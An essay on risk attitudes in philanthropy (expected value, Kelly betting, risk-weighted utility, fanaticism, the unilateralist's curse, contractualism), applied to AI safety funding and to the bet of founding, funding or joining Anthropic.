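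Coefficient Giving now lists some successes of its own. In 2017 it began funding David Baker's attempt to design proteins with machine learning, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its early grants for farm animal welfare helped campaigners win promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. Coefficient Giving also lists disappointments, including its work on genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria, which hasn't saved any lives yet, and its grantees' requests for pandemic funding after COVID-19, most of which governments never approved. These are also selected examples, but Coefficient Giving has records of all its grants and could publish its overall success rate.

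Coefficient Giving has no inherent preference for high or low risk, but it sometimes favours a safer option over one with a higher estimated value. It suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and it notes that failed bets have real downsides. A risk-neutral funder can accept both reasons, because taking them into account makes the estimate of expected value more accurate. But Coefficient Giving also looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable. If it applied that criterion strictly, it would reject some bets with the highest expected value and would no longer be risk-neutral.

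The comparison with venture capital leaves out the worst cases. A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* points out that shareholders in a limited company can't lose more than they invested, even if the company does enormous harm. The essay also compares giving to prospecting for gold, but a prospector's worst result is finding none. A funder who backs the wrong AI project can make a catastrophe more likely, and venture fund returns don't show how often that would happen.

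### Ruin

Some bets have a positive expected value each time and still lead to near-certain disaster when someone repeats them. Suppose a player has a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of losing all of it. The expected value of one round is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times the stake. If she stakes everything each time, she gets these results:

| Rounds | Average result, as a multiple of the first stake | Chance of having anything left |
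|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% |
| 50 | 2.69 | about 1 in 400 trillion |

After ten rounds she has either 1,024 times her first stake or nothing. Her average result is above her first stake only because the tiny chance of success comes with a huge prize. Each further round raises the expected value by 2%, so a player who looks only at expected value never has a reason to stop. If she never stops, she is certain to lose everything eventually.

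The rounds are independent, but their results don't average out like those of a hundred separate grants, because she stakes the whole pot each time and a single loss ends the game. If a hundred people with equal stakes each played one round, about 51 of them would double their money, and the group would probably end up with about as much money as it started with.

### The Kelly fraction

A player can avoid ruin by staking only part of her money each time. The Kelly fraction, which John Kelly published in 1956, is the share that makes her money grow fastest in the long run. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *q* = 1 − *p* the chance of losing, and *b* the profit on each dollar staked if she wins. If she stakes a fraction *f* of her money, a win multiplies her money by 1 + *bf* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many rounds, she wins a share *p* of them and loses a share *q*, so the logarithm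 of her money grows each round by about

G(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *bf*) + *q* ln(1 − *f*)

This is greatest where its slope is zero:

*pb* ÷ (1 + *bf*) = *q* ÷ (1 − *f*)

Solving for *f* gives

*f* = *p* − *q*/*b*

In the 51% game, *b* is 1, so she should stake 0.51 − 0.49 = 2% of her money. With a 60% chance of winning, she should stake 20%. The next table compares three ways of playing the 60% game for a hundred rounds. The typical result is what she has after winning exactly 60 of them.

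| Share staked each round | Typical result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5 times the starting money | 50 times |
| 40% | 0.78 times | 2,200 times |
| 100% | nothing | 83 million times |

The average result keeps rising as she stakes more, but the typical result gets worse above 20%. If she stakes 40%, she typically ends up poorer than she started, even though every bet had a positive expected value.

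An altruist should use the Kelly fraction when she bets the same resources repeatedly and the good they do grows roughly with their logarithm. A foundation investing its endowment before giving it away might be in this position. The same reasoning applies loosely to an organisation's credibility with governments. Each accurate warning makes the next one more persuasive, but one major false alarm could make governments stop listening for good.

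The Kelly formula is a poor guide to the size of an ordinary grant. A successful grant prevents deaths or lowers the risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't return money for the funder to bet again. The formula also gives a small donor the wrong stake if she applies it to her own savings. Suppose the good done depends on the logarithm of all donors' combined money. The best stake in the 51% game is then 2% of that common pool. A donor who owns 1% of the pool can stake all her money, provided the others aren't making the same bet. A donor who owns half of it should stake only 4% of his.

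### Bankman-Fried's gamble

Bankman-Fried took risk neutrality further than almost any other wealthy donor. Cowen asked him whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the total happiness they produce, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

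Bankman-Fried first asked whether the two Earths would be in separate universes. If they weren't, people from the first might have settled the second eventually, in which case copying Earth would not double the value. He also asked how anyone could know that the odds were as stated. He then set these doubts aside and accepted the game as a pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

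His mathematics was right for any fixed number of rounds. Ten rounds give a 0.12% chance of 1,024 Earths, which is better than keeping one Earth if you care only about expected value. But if the game never ends, the chance that any Earth survives falls to zero, so his answer no longer works.

His view on money was less clear. According to Elm Wealth (2026), an investment firm, he suggested in one interview that he might not stake everything he had, though he would still stake far more than most people. His own goals gave him a reason to be cautious. If he was the largest donor to the causes he cared about, he was closer to the donor who owns half the pool than to the one who owns 1%, and losing his fortune would hurt those causes more than doubling it would help them.

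FTX collapsed in November 2022, and that month 80,000 Hours withdrew its praise of the company's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The collapse doesn't refute risk neutrality, because a good bet can turn out badly and because the collapse involved fraud, of which a jury convicted him the following year. He had risked his customers' money as well as his own, which raises a separate moral question.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

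Rethink Priorities distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion. People may want to avoid the worst states of the world, avoid their own actions having no effect or doing harm, or avoid acting on probabilities they don't know.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows for the wish to avoid the worst, called risk-weighted expected utility. M-Phi's *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, explains how it relates to ordinary expected value. Put the possible outcomes in order from worst to best, with values *u*₁ to *u*ₖ. Start from the worst value, then add each improvement multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. The result is the ordinary expected value. Buchak's version first passes each of those probabilities through a function *r*:

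REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*P*ₖ) × (*u*ₖ − *u*ₖ₋₁)

Here *P*₂ is the chance of doing at least as well as *u*₂. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², uncertain improvements count for less. A 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is then worth 0 + (0.01 × 5,000) = 50 deaths prevented, so the grant that is certain to prevent 500 is worth ten times as much.

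That calculation treats everything else in the world as fixed. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, also considers a world that is already at risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe with a value of −100, and otherwise the value is 0. A safety project would cut the chance of catastrophe to 9%. A health project would add 1.11 if there is no catastrophe. Each project would raise expected value by 1, but their risk-weighted values differ.

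| | Expected value | Risk-weighted value, with *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| No project | −10 | −19 |
| Health project | −9 | −18.1 |
| Safety project | −9 | −17.2 |

Someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes would value the safety project twice as much as the health project, because the safety project works like insurance. That extra weight also means she would give less than a risk-neutral funder to a project that makes a wonderful future slightly more likely.

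This kind of risk aversion may not change the choice between a safe and a risky AI safety grant. Suppose the only question is whether a catastrophe happens, and its probability is 5%. The invented grant might cut that probability by 0.02 percentage points or raise it by 0.01, but on average it lowers it to 4.998%. A grant certain to cut the probability by 0.0015 points would leave it at 4.9985%. The risky grant is therefore better for the world, however much someone dreads a catastrophe, and her only reason to object is that she is more likely to have achieved nothing herself.

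Buchak's theory has a problem with repeated decisions. Wilkinson cites the philosopher Ray Briggs, who showed that following such a theory one decision at a time can conflict with following it for all the decisions at once. Suppose a funder is considering two independent grants, each with a 50% chance of gaining 28 units and a 50% chance of losing 10. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², one grant is worth −10 + (0.25 × 38) = −0.5, so she should turn it down. But both together are worth −20 + (0.5625 × 38) + (0.0625 × 38) = +3.75, so she should accept the pair. Her decision therefore depends on whether the proposals arrive at the same time, which is a serious fault in a rule for running a foundation. She could avoid this by always judging her whole programme at once, but by that logic she should also include the grants of every other funder who shares her aims, and then she would be nearly risk-neutral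 about her own.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew raises a more basic worry in M-Phi's *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), which is that someone who departs from expected utility in this way will prefer some actions to others that she herself estimates to be more valuable. Buchak's supporters can answer that a reasonable person cares about a gamble's estimated value but may also care about how badly it could go.

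Aversion to unknown probabilities works differently. Suppose the funder thinks the safety staff have somewhere between a 5% and a 25% chance of success. With the same 10% chance of harm, the grant is worth between 0 and +0.40. One rule that Buchak discusses takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest values. If the funder gives three quarters of the weight to the lowest, the grant is worth +0.10, no more than the alternative. AI safety grants will often rank below alternatives under this rule because their probabilities are so hard to estimate. But the result depends on the range she chooses and the weight she gives its lower end, and she may have no better basis for those numbers than for a single estimate.

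### Wanting to make a difference

Many donors would be unhappy to learn that their gift had achieved nothing, even if it had been a good bet. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Mustafa, a donor with $1,000 who thinks that each of two charities has a 50% chance of doing no net good. One looks slightly better, but he is tempted to split the money because that could cut the chance that his gift does no good to 25%. Mustafa is averse to risk in the difference he himself makes, and the paper argues that this conflicts with simply wanting the world to go well.

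They illustrate the conflict with a coin toss. The numbers below measure how good the world will be, with the bonus in option B set to 1.

| | Heads | Tails | Difference the agent makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| Option B | 10 | 21 | 0 or 21 |

Option A leads to a world worth 10 or 20, with equal chances. Option B leads to a world worth 10 or 21, also with equal chances, so B is better for the world. Someone who wants to be sure of having helped may still choose A, because she is guaranteed to make a difference of 10 with A but might make none with B. That choice violates stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

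The problem gets worse when several people act this way. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will work. If both want to be sure of making a difference, they will choose the safe projects and together save four lives but do some harm. The two risky projects together would certainly have saved four lives without the harm. Two AI safety funders could make the same mistake. Even if one of two rival research methods is certain to work, each funder might refuse to back a method with a 50% chance of failure and instead fund something safer and less useful.

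*Better difference-making views*, a 2024 post, adds that this attitude can lead someone who is especially anxious not to cause harm to do nothing, because almost any action might backfire. Snowden (2015) also concludes that risk aversion is unjustified when someone's preferences are altruistic, but he allows for a practical exception. A donor whose first few gifts fail may lose heart and stop giving, so she may be right to choose some safer projects early on.

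Another practical defence is that people can often see what their own project achieved much better than its effect on the whole world, so a funder who insists on visible results may avoid some worthless projects. Greaves and colleagues also consider whether making a difference gives people's lives meaning. They don't call the wish to make a difference immoral, only distinct from pure benevolence. That distinction is enough of an objection for a professional funder, because her grantees and the public have no reason to care whether she feels useful.

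### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Risk neutrality leads to its strangest results when the chance of success is almost zero. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can give $2,000 to a malaria charity and certainly prevent one death, or give it to research on computers made from positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. Her gift to the research, and only her gift, has a tiny chance of making it possible to create infinitely many happy lives.

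The expected value of the research is higher, however small that chance is. Finite values can give the same result. If the chance of success is one in a trillion and each life counts equally, a prize of more than a trillion lives outweighs one certain life. Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough prize always makes such a bet better than a modest certain good. Bankman-Fried accepted risk neutrality for finite numbers, but told Cowen that the mathematics became nasty once infinite happiness was possible, and that he knew of nobody with a good answer.

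Buchak's theory doesn't necessarily avoid fanaticism. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion, so the prize has to be a million times larger, but a large enough prize still justifies the bet. To avoid fanaticism, a person has to ignore probabilities below some threshold or put a ceiling on how much any outcome can count. Most people's intuitions favour something like this. Wilkinson doesn't trust those intuitions, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

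He then argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. Lowering the chance very slightly again to save vastly more lives seems like a further improvement. After enough steps, each of which looked like an improvement, the chance of saving anyone is tiny. Someone who rejects the final bet must therefore reject one of the steps, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Wilkinson admits that some people will find it easier to reject a step than to accept the conclusion.

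Rejecting fanaticism also creates a dilemma about scale. If one gamble is better than another, it should presumably still be better when every outcome is twice as large. Someone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or accept that tiny differences in probability can matter enormously. If they keep the principle, then for some pair of probabilities, as close together as you like, a trivial benefit at the slightly higher probability is no worse than an astronomical benefit at the slightly lower one. Putting a ceiling on value means giving up the principle, because doubling a prize near the ceiling can't double its value.

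Wilkinson's most surprising argument is that a donor's choice between malaria nets and positronium research can depend on how unsure she is about ancient Egypt, which neither gift can affect. Suppose she would rather save one life for certain than take a tiny chance of saving any number of lives. If she cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, that total includes the lives of the ancient Egyptians, and she doesn't know how good those were. For some very wide spreads of uncertainty about the past, adding the past's value to both options gives the risky one at least as good a chance of reaching every possible total, and a better chance of reaching some of them. By stochastic dominance, she must then prefer the risky option.

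It gets odder if she can do research. Suppose she is uncertain how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, and years of study would tell her exactly. Whatever she learned, she would go back to preferring the certain life. She knows this in advance, but until she does the research she has to prefer the gamble. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism. He has since defended the Egyptian argument against two critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

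These arguments show that every consistent position has drawbacks, and people can reasonably disagree about which position has the least serious ones. A donor who cares only about the difference she makes can leave Egypt out of her calculations, but she then faces the objections from Greaves and colleagues. A donor who caps value has to explain why the last lives below the cap count for less than the first.

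For an AI safety funder, it matters where a tiny probability comes from. Suppose 10,000 researchers each cut the chance of a catastrophe by one in ten million. Together they cut it by 0.1 percentage points, which is a lot if billions of lives are at stake. If each researcher ignored her own contribution as too small to count, the whole benefit would be lost. The positronium donor's probability is tiny because the research itself is very unlikely ever to work, no matter how many people join in. Her estimate is also almost entirely guesswork, so a sensible prior would shrink it enormously before she had to decide whether fanaticism is true.

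## Bets that put outsiders at risk

When a grant fails, the funder usually loses only her own money, but a bet on AI can also harm people who never agreed to it. If several people can make such a bet, the least cautious one decides for everyone. Even a bet that is good on average may wrong the people it endangers. Both worries apply to founding, funding or joining an AI company to make AI safer, which is one of the largest bets in AI safety.

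### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help others develop defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. His view prevails because any of them can reveal the secret and nobody can take it back.

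When any one of several actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, so the group takes harmful actions too often. This is called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five laboratories could each publish a dangerous method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each laboratory has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty laboratories, the chance is 88%.

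The actors in this example are neither selfish nor biased towards action. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each actor's estimate equals the act's true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of that error, a single actor goes ahead 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The curse resembles the optimizer's curse, except that several people estimate the value of one act instead of one person estimating the value of several. It is strongest when the act is only mildly harmful, because few people will mistake a disaster for a benefit. Many AI safety projects might do either good or harm on balance, so somebody is likely to misjudge them.

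The pressure of a race can push people into bets that put outsiders at risk. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

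The same mathematics applies to vetoes. If five people must all agree before a good project can start, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, they will block it 41% of the time.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who can act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe several ways to follow it.

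The most obvious remedy is to share information. A laboratory that has overlooked a way to misuse its method may change its mind once another laboratory points it out. But the actors may not know about each other, and sometimes they disagree about whether to share the information at all. People can also still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

An actor who can't consult the others can still correct her estimate. Her decision makes a difference only if nobody else would have acted. In that case, everyone else was less optimistic than she was, which is evidence that her estimate is too high. In one version of the model, acts are as likely to be good as bad, and errors are about as large as the real differences in value. Each actor should go ahead only if she estimates a benefit of at least 0.54 standard deviations when there are two actors, or at least 1 when there are four.

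She can also keep her opinion and let the group decide. If the five laboratories vote, a harmful publication needs at least three mistaken votes, and the chance of that is under 1%. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce the risk from 41% to 10%, though Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend it. Biologists coordinated better in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following year. If nobody can organise a vote, each actor can consider how it would probably turn out.

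It is harder to decide who should vote. If only those able to act may vote, the result may be skewed, because the vote leaves out people who thought the act was wrong and so never acquired the means to do it. This matters a great deal for AI, because people who think it is wrong to build the most powerful models don't start companies that build them. A vote among those companies would mostly count optimists. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the act would affect, and excluding any actor who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

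### When deference blocks good actions

Deferring to the majority would also have prevented some admirable acts. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to those documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among them would have stopped him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a web forum essay, adds Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who campaigned for doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and often punishment if they don't, so a general rule of deference would hold back progress even more. On this view, anyone who wants to stop an action should argue from the specific harm it would do.

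Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past. If people used to defer too much for other reasons, the curse may have pushed them closer to the right balance. That balance could differ in a field where people win prizes for being first.

One commenter on the essay gives a better answer to the historical examples. The curse arises among people who share a goal but disagree about whether an action would serve it, and Tubman and the slaveholders had different goals. An AI safety researcher therefore has little reason to defer to a rival company that wants to sell its product, and much more reason to worry if most other safety researchers think her project will do harm. Another commenter proposes that people think independently and act jointly. This preserves the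 variety of opinion that makes a group's judgement useful, but it works only if people can disagree openly without losing their jobs or funding.

### Risk without consent

A vote among safety researchers would still leave out almost everyone an AI catastrophe would kill. If a bet does have a positive expected value, does that entitle someone to risk other people's lives on it?

Anyone who judges acts by expected value alone has to accept some bets that put outsiders at risk, because enough gains to some people can outweigh any loss to others. Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, instead hold that an act is right only if one can justify it to each person it affects, and that a complaint does not grow stronger because other people share it. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates the difference with Ann, who has a terminal illness. A contractualist would save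 her life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, whereas a utilitarian would let her die if there were enough headaches to prevent.

Almost everything people do carries some small risk of killing someone, and contractualists need an account of when that risk is acceptable. A driver delivering milk might kill a pedestrian, who would have a far stronger complaint than anyone who had to go without milk. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are disguised ways of adding up harms. The others, she thinks, would forbid all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct.

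*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) sets out a version meant to avoid this result. Rüger describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The values below are based on the assumption that full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0.

| | What each child faces | Expected deaths | Expected value to each child |
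|---|---|---|---|
| Safe vaccine | Certain survival, with one leg paralysed | 0 | 8 |
| Risky vaccine | 99.9% chance of full health, 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 | 9.99 |

Frick's version is *ex ante* contractualism, which discounts each child's complaint by the chance that the harm will happen to her. A 0.1% risk of death gives a child a much weaker complaint than the certain loss of the use of a leg, so doctors should give the risky vaccine. They could tell every family, including the bereaved ones, that they chose what was best for their child on the information they had.

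*Ex post* contractualism compares the complaints people will have once the outcomes are known. If a million children get the riskier vaccine and their risks are independent, at least one will almost certainly die, and her complaint will be stronger than any child's complaint about a leg. On this view, doctors should therefore give the safe vaccine, even though every family would have preferred the other one. The *ex ante* answer seems better in this case, because it is hard to see whom the doctors would protect by refusing every child the better bet.

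But Rüger raises a problem for Frick with a third vaccine, which is certain to fail in exactly 1,000 children who carry a particular gene. If doctors have a list of these children, then on Frick's view they may not give the vaccine, because those children face certain death. If a computer failure destroys the list, each child again faces a 0.1% risk as far as anyone knows, and the doctors may give it. Rüger thinks losing a list can't make that much moral difference. Frick would allow doctors to skip a test for the gene only if the test cost more than anyone could fairly expect them to spend, so they could not choose to remain ignorant. That weakens Rüger's objection but doesn't answer it when the list can't be recovered.

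Rüger also argues that the ex ante view brings back the adding up of harms across people that contractualists wanted to avoid. Suppose a villain holds 26 hostages and will either kill one of them or slightly disfigure the other 25. If nobody knows which hostage would die, each has a better expected result if the villain kills (9.62 on the same scale, against 9.52), so the ex ante view implies that you should let someone die to spare the rest a minor injury. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that someone who holds the ex ante view can't explain why society owes compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices.

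Both versions have a further problem with AI, because its victims might all die together. Suppose a vaccine carries a 0.1% risk of death for each of a million children, and there is a 0.1% risk that AI kills everyone on Earth. Each person's risk is the same, so ex ante contractualists find the individual complaints equally strong. Rüger thinks ex post contractualists should consider how likely it is that anyone will have the complaint. On his reading, they would object less to the AI risk, since the vaccine is nearly certain to kill somebody but there is only a 0.1% chance that AI kills anybody. Yet the expected number of deaths is about 8 million from AI and 1,000 from the vaccine. If different people's complaints can't be added together, it is hard to explain why everyone dying is so much worse than one person dying.

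The ex ante view still provides a useful test for AI companies. A company can't justify its risks to a subsistence farmer by pointing to profits, or to products she will never use. It might be able to argue that its existence makes her safer. But while anyone can check the odds from a vaccine trial, this claim rests largely on the estimates of the company's founders, who may be the most optimistic of the people who considered starting such a company.

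Neither version of contractualism requires anyone's actual consent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, came closer to requiring it. He wrote that private companies should never have the power to endanger everyone alive, and that he supported efforts to keep them from getting it. He estimated at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's entire future. He took the job anyway because he saw what a wiser world would permit as a separate question from what one person should do in the actual world.

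### Founding a safer AI company

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, saying that they would put safety first. They argued that some safety research requires access to the most powerful models, so an organisation doing that research should be able to build them. Building them means competing with other AI companies for money, staff and customers.

As a simple model of this bet, suppose the new company makes its rivals hurry, which raises everyone's risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Suppose it also has a probability *p* of leading the field, in place of a less careful company, when the most dangerous systems arrive, and that this would lower the risk by 10 points. The expected change in risk is then (1 − 10*p*) percentage points.

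| Chance of leading | Expected change in risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | +0.5 points |
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | −1 point |
| 40% | −3 points |

The company breaks even at *p* = 10%. If competition adds 2 points instead of 1, it breaks even at 20%, and if its lead is also worth only 5 points instead of 10, at 40%. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. In this model, *p* is the chance of taking the lead from a less careful company. If two safety-minded companies enter the race and the second can win only by overtaking the first, the second does little except add to the competition.

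It also shows how the unilateralist's curse could work here. Suppose the true chance of leading is 5%, which means founding the company does harm, and five teams each estimate that chance with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Each team has a 16% chance of estimating it above 10%, and there is a 58% chance that at least one team will. If the prospect of becoming rich raises every estimate by 2.5 points, the chance that at least one team's estimate exceeds 10% rises to 84%.

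### The dispute over the race

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote Open Philanthropy's case for hits-based giving, now works at Anthropic and is one of its main defenders. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued that competing does little harm because most of the other players would race anyway, some because they don't believe in the danger and others because they may not mind it. He thought Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. If everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he would expect progress to slow only slightly and the people still building AI to care less about safety.

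He also described three ways a company at the frontier can reduce risk. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can attract staff and customers by behaving responsibly, which pushes rivals to do the same. And it can tell the world what powerful models do. A company has to be competitive to provide these benefits, but it doesn't have to be first, so the model should count them as a separate gain. If they are worth half a percentage point, the break-even chance of leading falls from 10% to 5%.

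Karnofsky is far from neutral, as he pointed out. He is married to Anthropic's president, who co-founded the company, and he has a large financial stake in it.

Critics who think Anthropic does more harm than good give a much higher estimate of the harm from competition. Early on, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left several people, including early investor Dustin Moskovitz, with the impression that the company would not push the frontier of what AI can do. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said did push the frontier. Some employees say the company never made an explicit commitment and was describing its strategy at the time. Even so, a company that stays just behind its rivals puts less pressure on them than one that overtakes them, so anyone who estimated the harm from competition by assuming Anthropic would stay behind should now raise that estimate.

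The two sides also disagree about whether more safety research makes up for lost time. One defender compared roughly $0.1 billion of spending on AI safety with $200 billion on making AI more capable, and argued that a company adding about $1 billion to the first and $10 billion to the second would speed up safety far more in proportion. A critic answered that safety research may depend on a series of insights that have to come in order, in which case extra money wouldn't speed it up much. He also thought humanity was more likely to survive through a ban on AI research than through a technical solution, and in that case every month matters. The defender's comparison can't settle the dispute, because a tenfold increase in safety spending would help little if money can't produce the missing insights.

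Karnofsky accepts the moral principle behind much of the criticism. He agrees that joining a race would be wrong, in the way that littering is, if everyone wanted to slow down and raced only because the others did. But he denies that AI companies are in that situation. Carlsmith similarly argues that an example of restraint would not influence companies that would race ahead whatever anyone else did. The argument therefore depends partly on how many of Anthropic's rivals would slow down if the others did.

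Regulation could make all AI companies slow down, and Karnofsky thinks nobody can get the risk really low without it. Critics accuse Anthropic of working to weaken laws that might have done this, including SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. One employee replied that he and many others at AI companies had supported that bill. He opposed only very detailed rules, because he thought writing the thinking of 2023 into law would have been a serious mistake. That worry is reasonable in a young science, but a company that profits from looser rules is a poor judge of how detailed the rules should be.

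Carlsmith thought Anthropic was good for the world in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he would like. When he pictured the AI industry with and without the company, he felt worse about the version without it. He acknowledged that this comparison can mislead, because without Anthropic its staff would be doing something else, and some might do more good in governments or non-profits.

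### Funding it and joining it

An investor's bet differs from a founder's, because the company might have found the money elsewhere. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives much of his money to AI safety, was an early investor in Anthropic. People often ask him why he invests in a technology that worries him, and he answers that well-known AI founders raise money easily, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic if he hadn't. His investments also do best if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks his donations will be most needed.

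The first part of this defence also reduces the credit Tallinn can claim. If other investors would have replaced his money at once, it did little harm by speeding up AI, but it also did little to create a safer company. He can still claim credit for his donations and for any difference he made as an investor who cared about safety. He thinks the founders wanted to keep the profit motive of venture capital out of their early strategy, which would be a benefit if it worked.

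Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought raised the risk, or become biased in its favour. Tallinn admitted that the worry about signalling had made him hesitate too. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, but he added that the difference may yet become apparent.

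Joining the company is another separate bet. Carlsmith thought someone who works for a harmful organisation should normally expect to add to the harm. But he knew people doing safety work in organisations he trusted less than Anthropic, and he thought they were right to be there. He cared more about whether his own work, on the character and values of Anthropic's Claude models, would help. A safety researcher who makes a company safer may also make it more successful, so she has to count both effects, as with any technical safety work.

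Carlsmith listed several drawbacks of joining Anthropic. The company already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, so they may come to think alike and make the same mistakes. Outsiders may take his job as an endorsement. He needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, though he can write freely about AI otherwise. He may also come to share his colleagues' beliefs.

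Owning shares makes the last problem worse. If Anthropic gave up some business for safety, employees with shares would lose money, perhaps a lot. Carlsmith decided to accept his shares for now, partly because he could give some of the money away, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. Another employee said that owning shares had almost no effect on decisions at work, and a reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. A third employee has made a legally binding pledge to donate half of their shares to charity. Donating doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone who plans to do good with her shares still wants them to rise in value.

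### Judging a bet that is still running

Nobody will know for years, if ever, whether Anthropic made an AI catastrophe more or less likely. The people making the bet can still test it along the way by writing down what they expect to see if it is working and what they expect to see if it isn't. Each prediction needs a date, a probability under each assumption, and a clear description of what would count as the prediction coming true.

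For example, suppose a donor thinks the company's chance of leading is equally likely to be 20% or 5%. Her average is 12.5%, which lowers the risk by 0.25 points in the model. She then writes down a prediction that two rivals will adopt one of the company's safety measures within a year. She gives this a probability of 60% if the company's prospects are good and 30% if they are poor.

| What happens | Chance that its prospects are good | Average chance of leading | Expected change in risk |
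|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 12.5% | −0.25 points |
| The prediction comes true | 67% | 15% | −0.5 points |
| The prediction fails | 36% | 10.5% | −0.05 points |
| It fails, and so does a second, independent one with the same odds | 25% | 8.7% | +0.13 points |

One failed prediction leaves the bet's expected value barely positive, and two make it negative. The donor can learn this without waiting to see who leads the race. But the predictions have to be more likely to come true if Anthropic is making AI safer than if it has become an ordinary competitor. Rapid revenue growth is about equally likely in both cases, so it gives her very little evidence about which is true.

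Karnofsky's three ways of reducing risk can all serve as tests. A donor could check whether rivals copy Anthropic's safety measures, whether they start to compete on safety, and whether anything Anthropic reveals about its models leads a government to act. Anthropic gave donors another test in 2023, when it promised to behave as though AI might be very hard to make safe until it had good evidence otherwise, and to raise the alarm if the evidence turned out badly. Critics have asked what findings would trigger that alarm and who would decide.

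Employees can set conditions for leaving in advance. One who joined Anthropic in 2021 wrote down some events that would make him resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards that increasingly dangerous models require. He also decided not to count his pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Conditions like these guard against the gradual change in outlook that Carlsmith worried about. They are less useful if the company can avoid breaking a rule by rewriting it, a problem a reader raised after Anthropic revised the policy in 2026.

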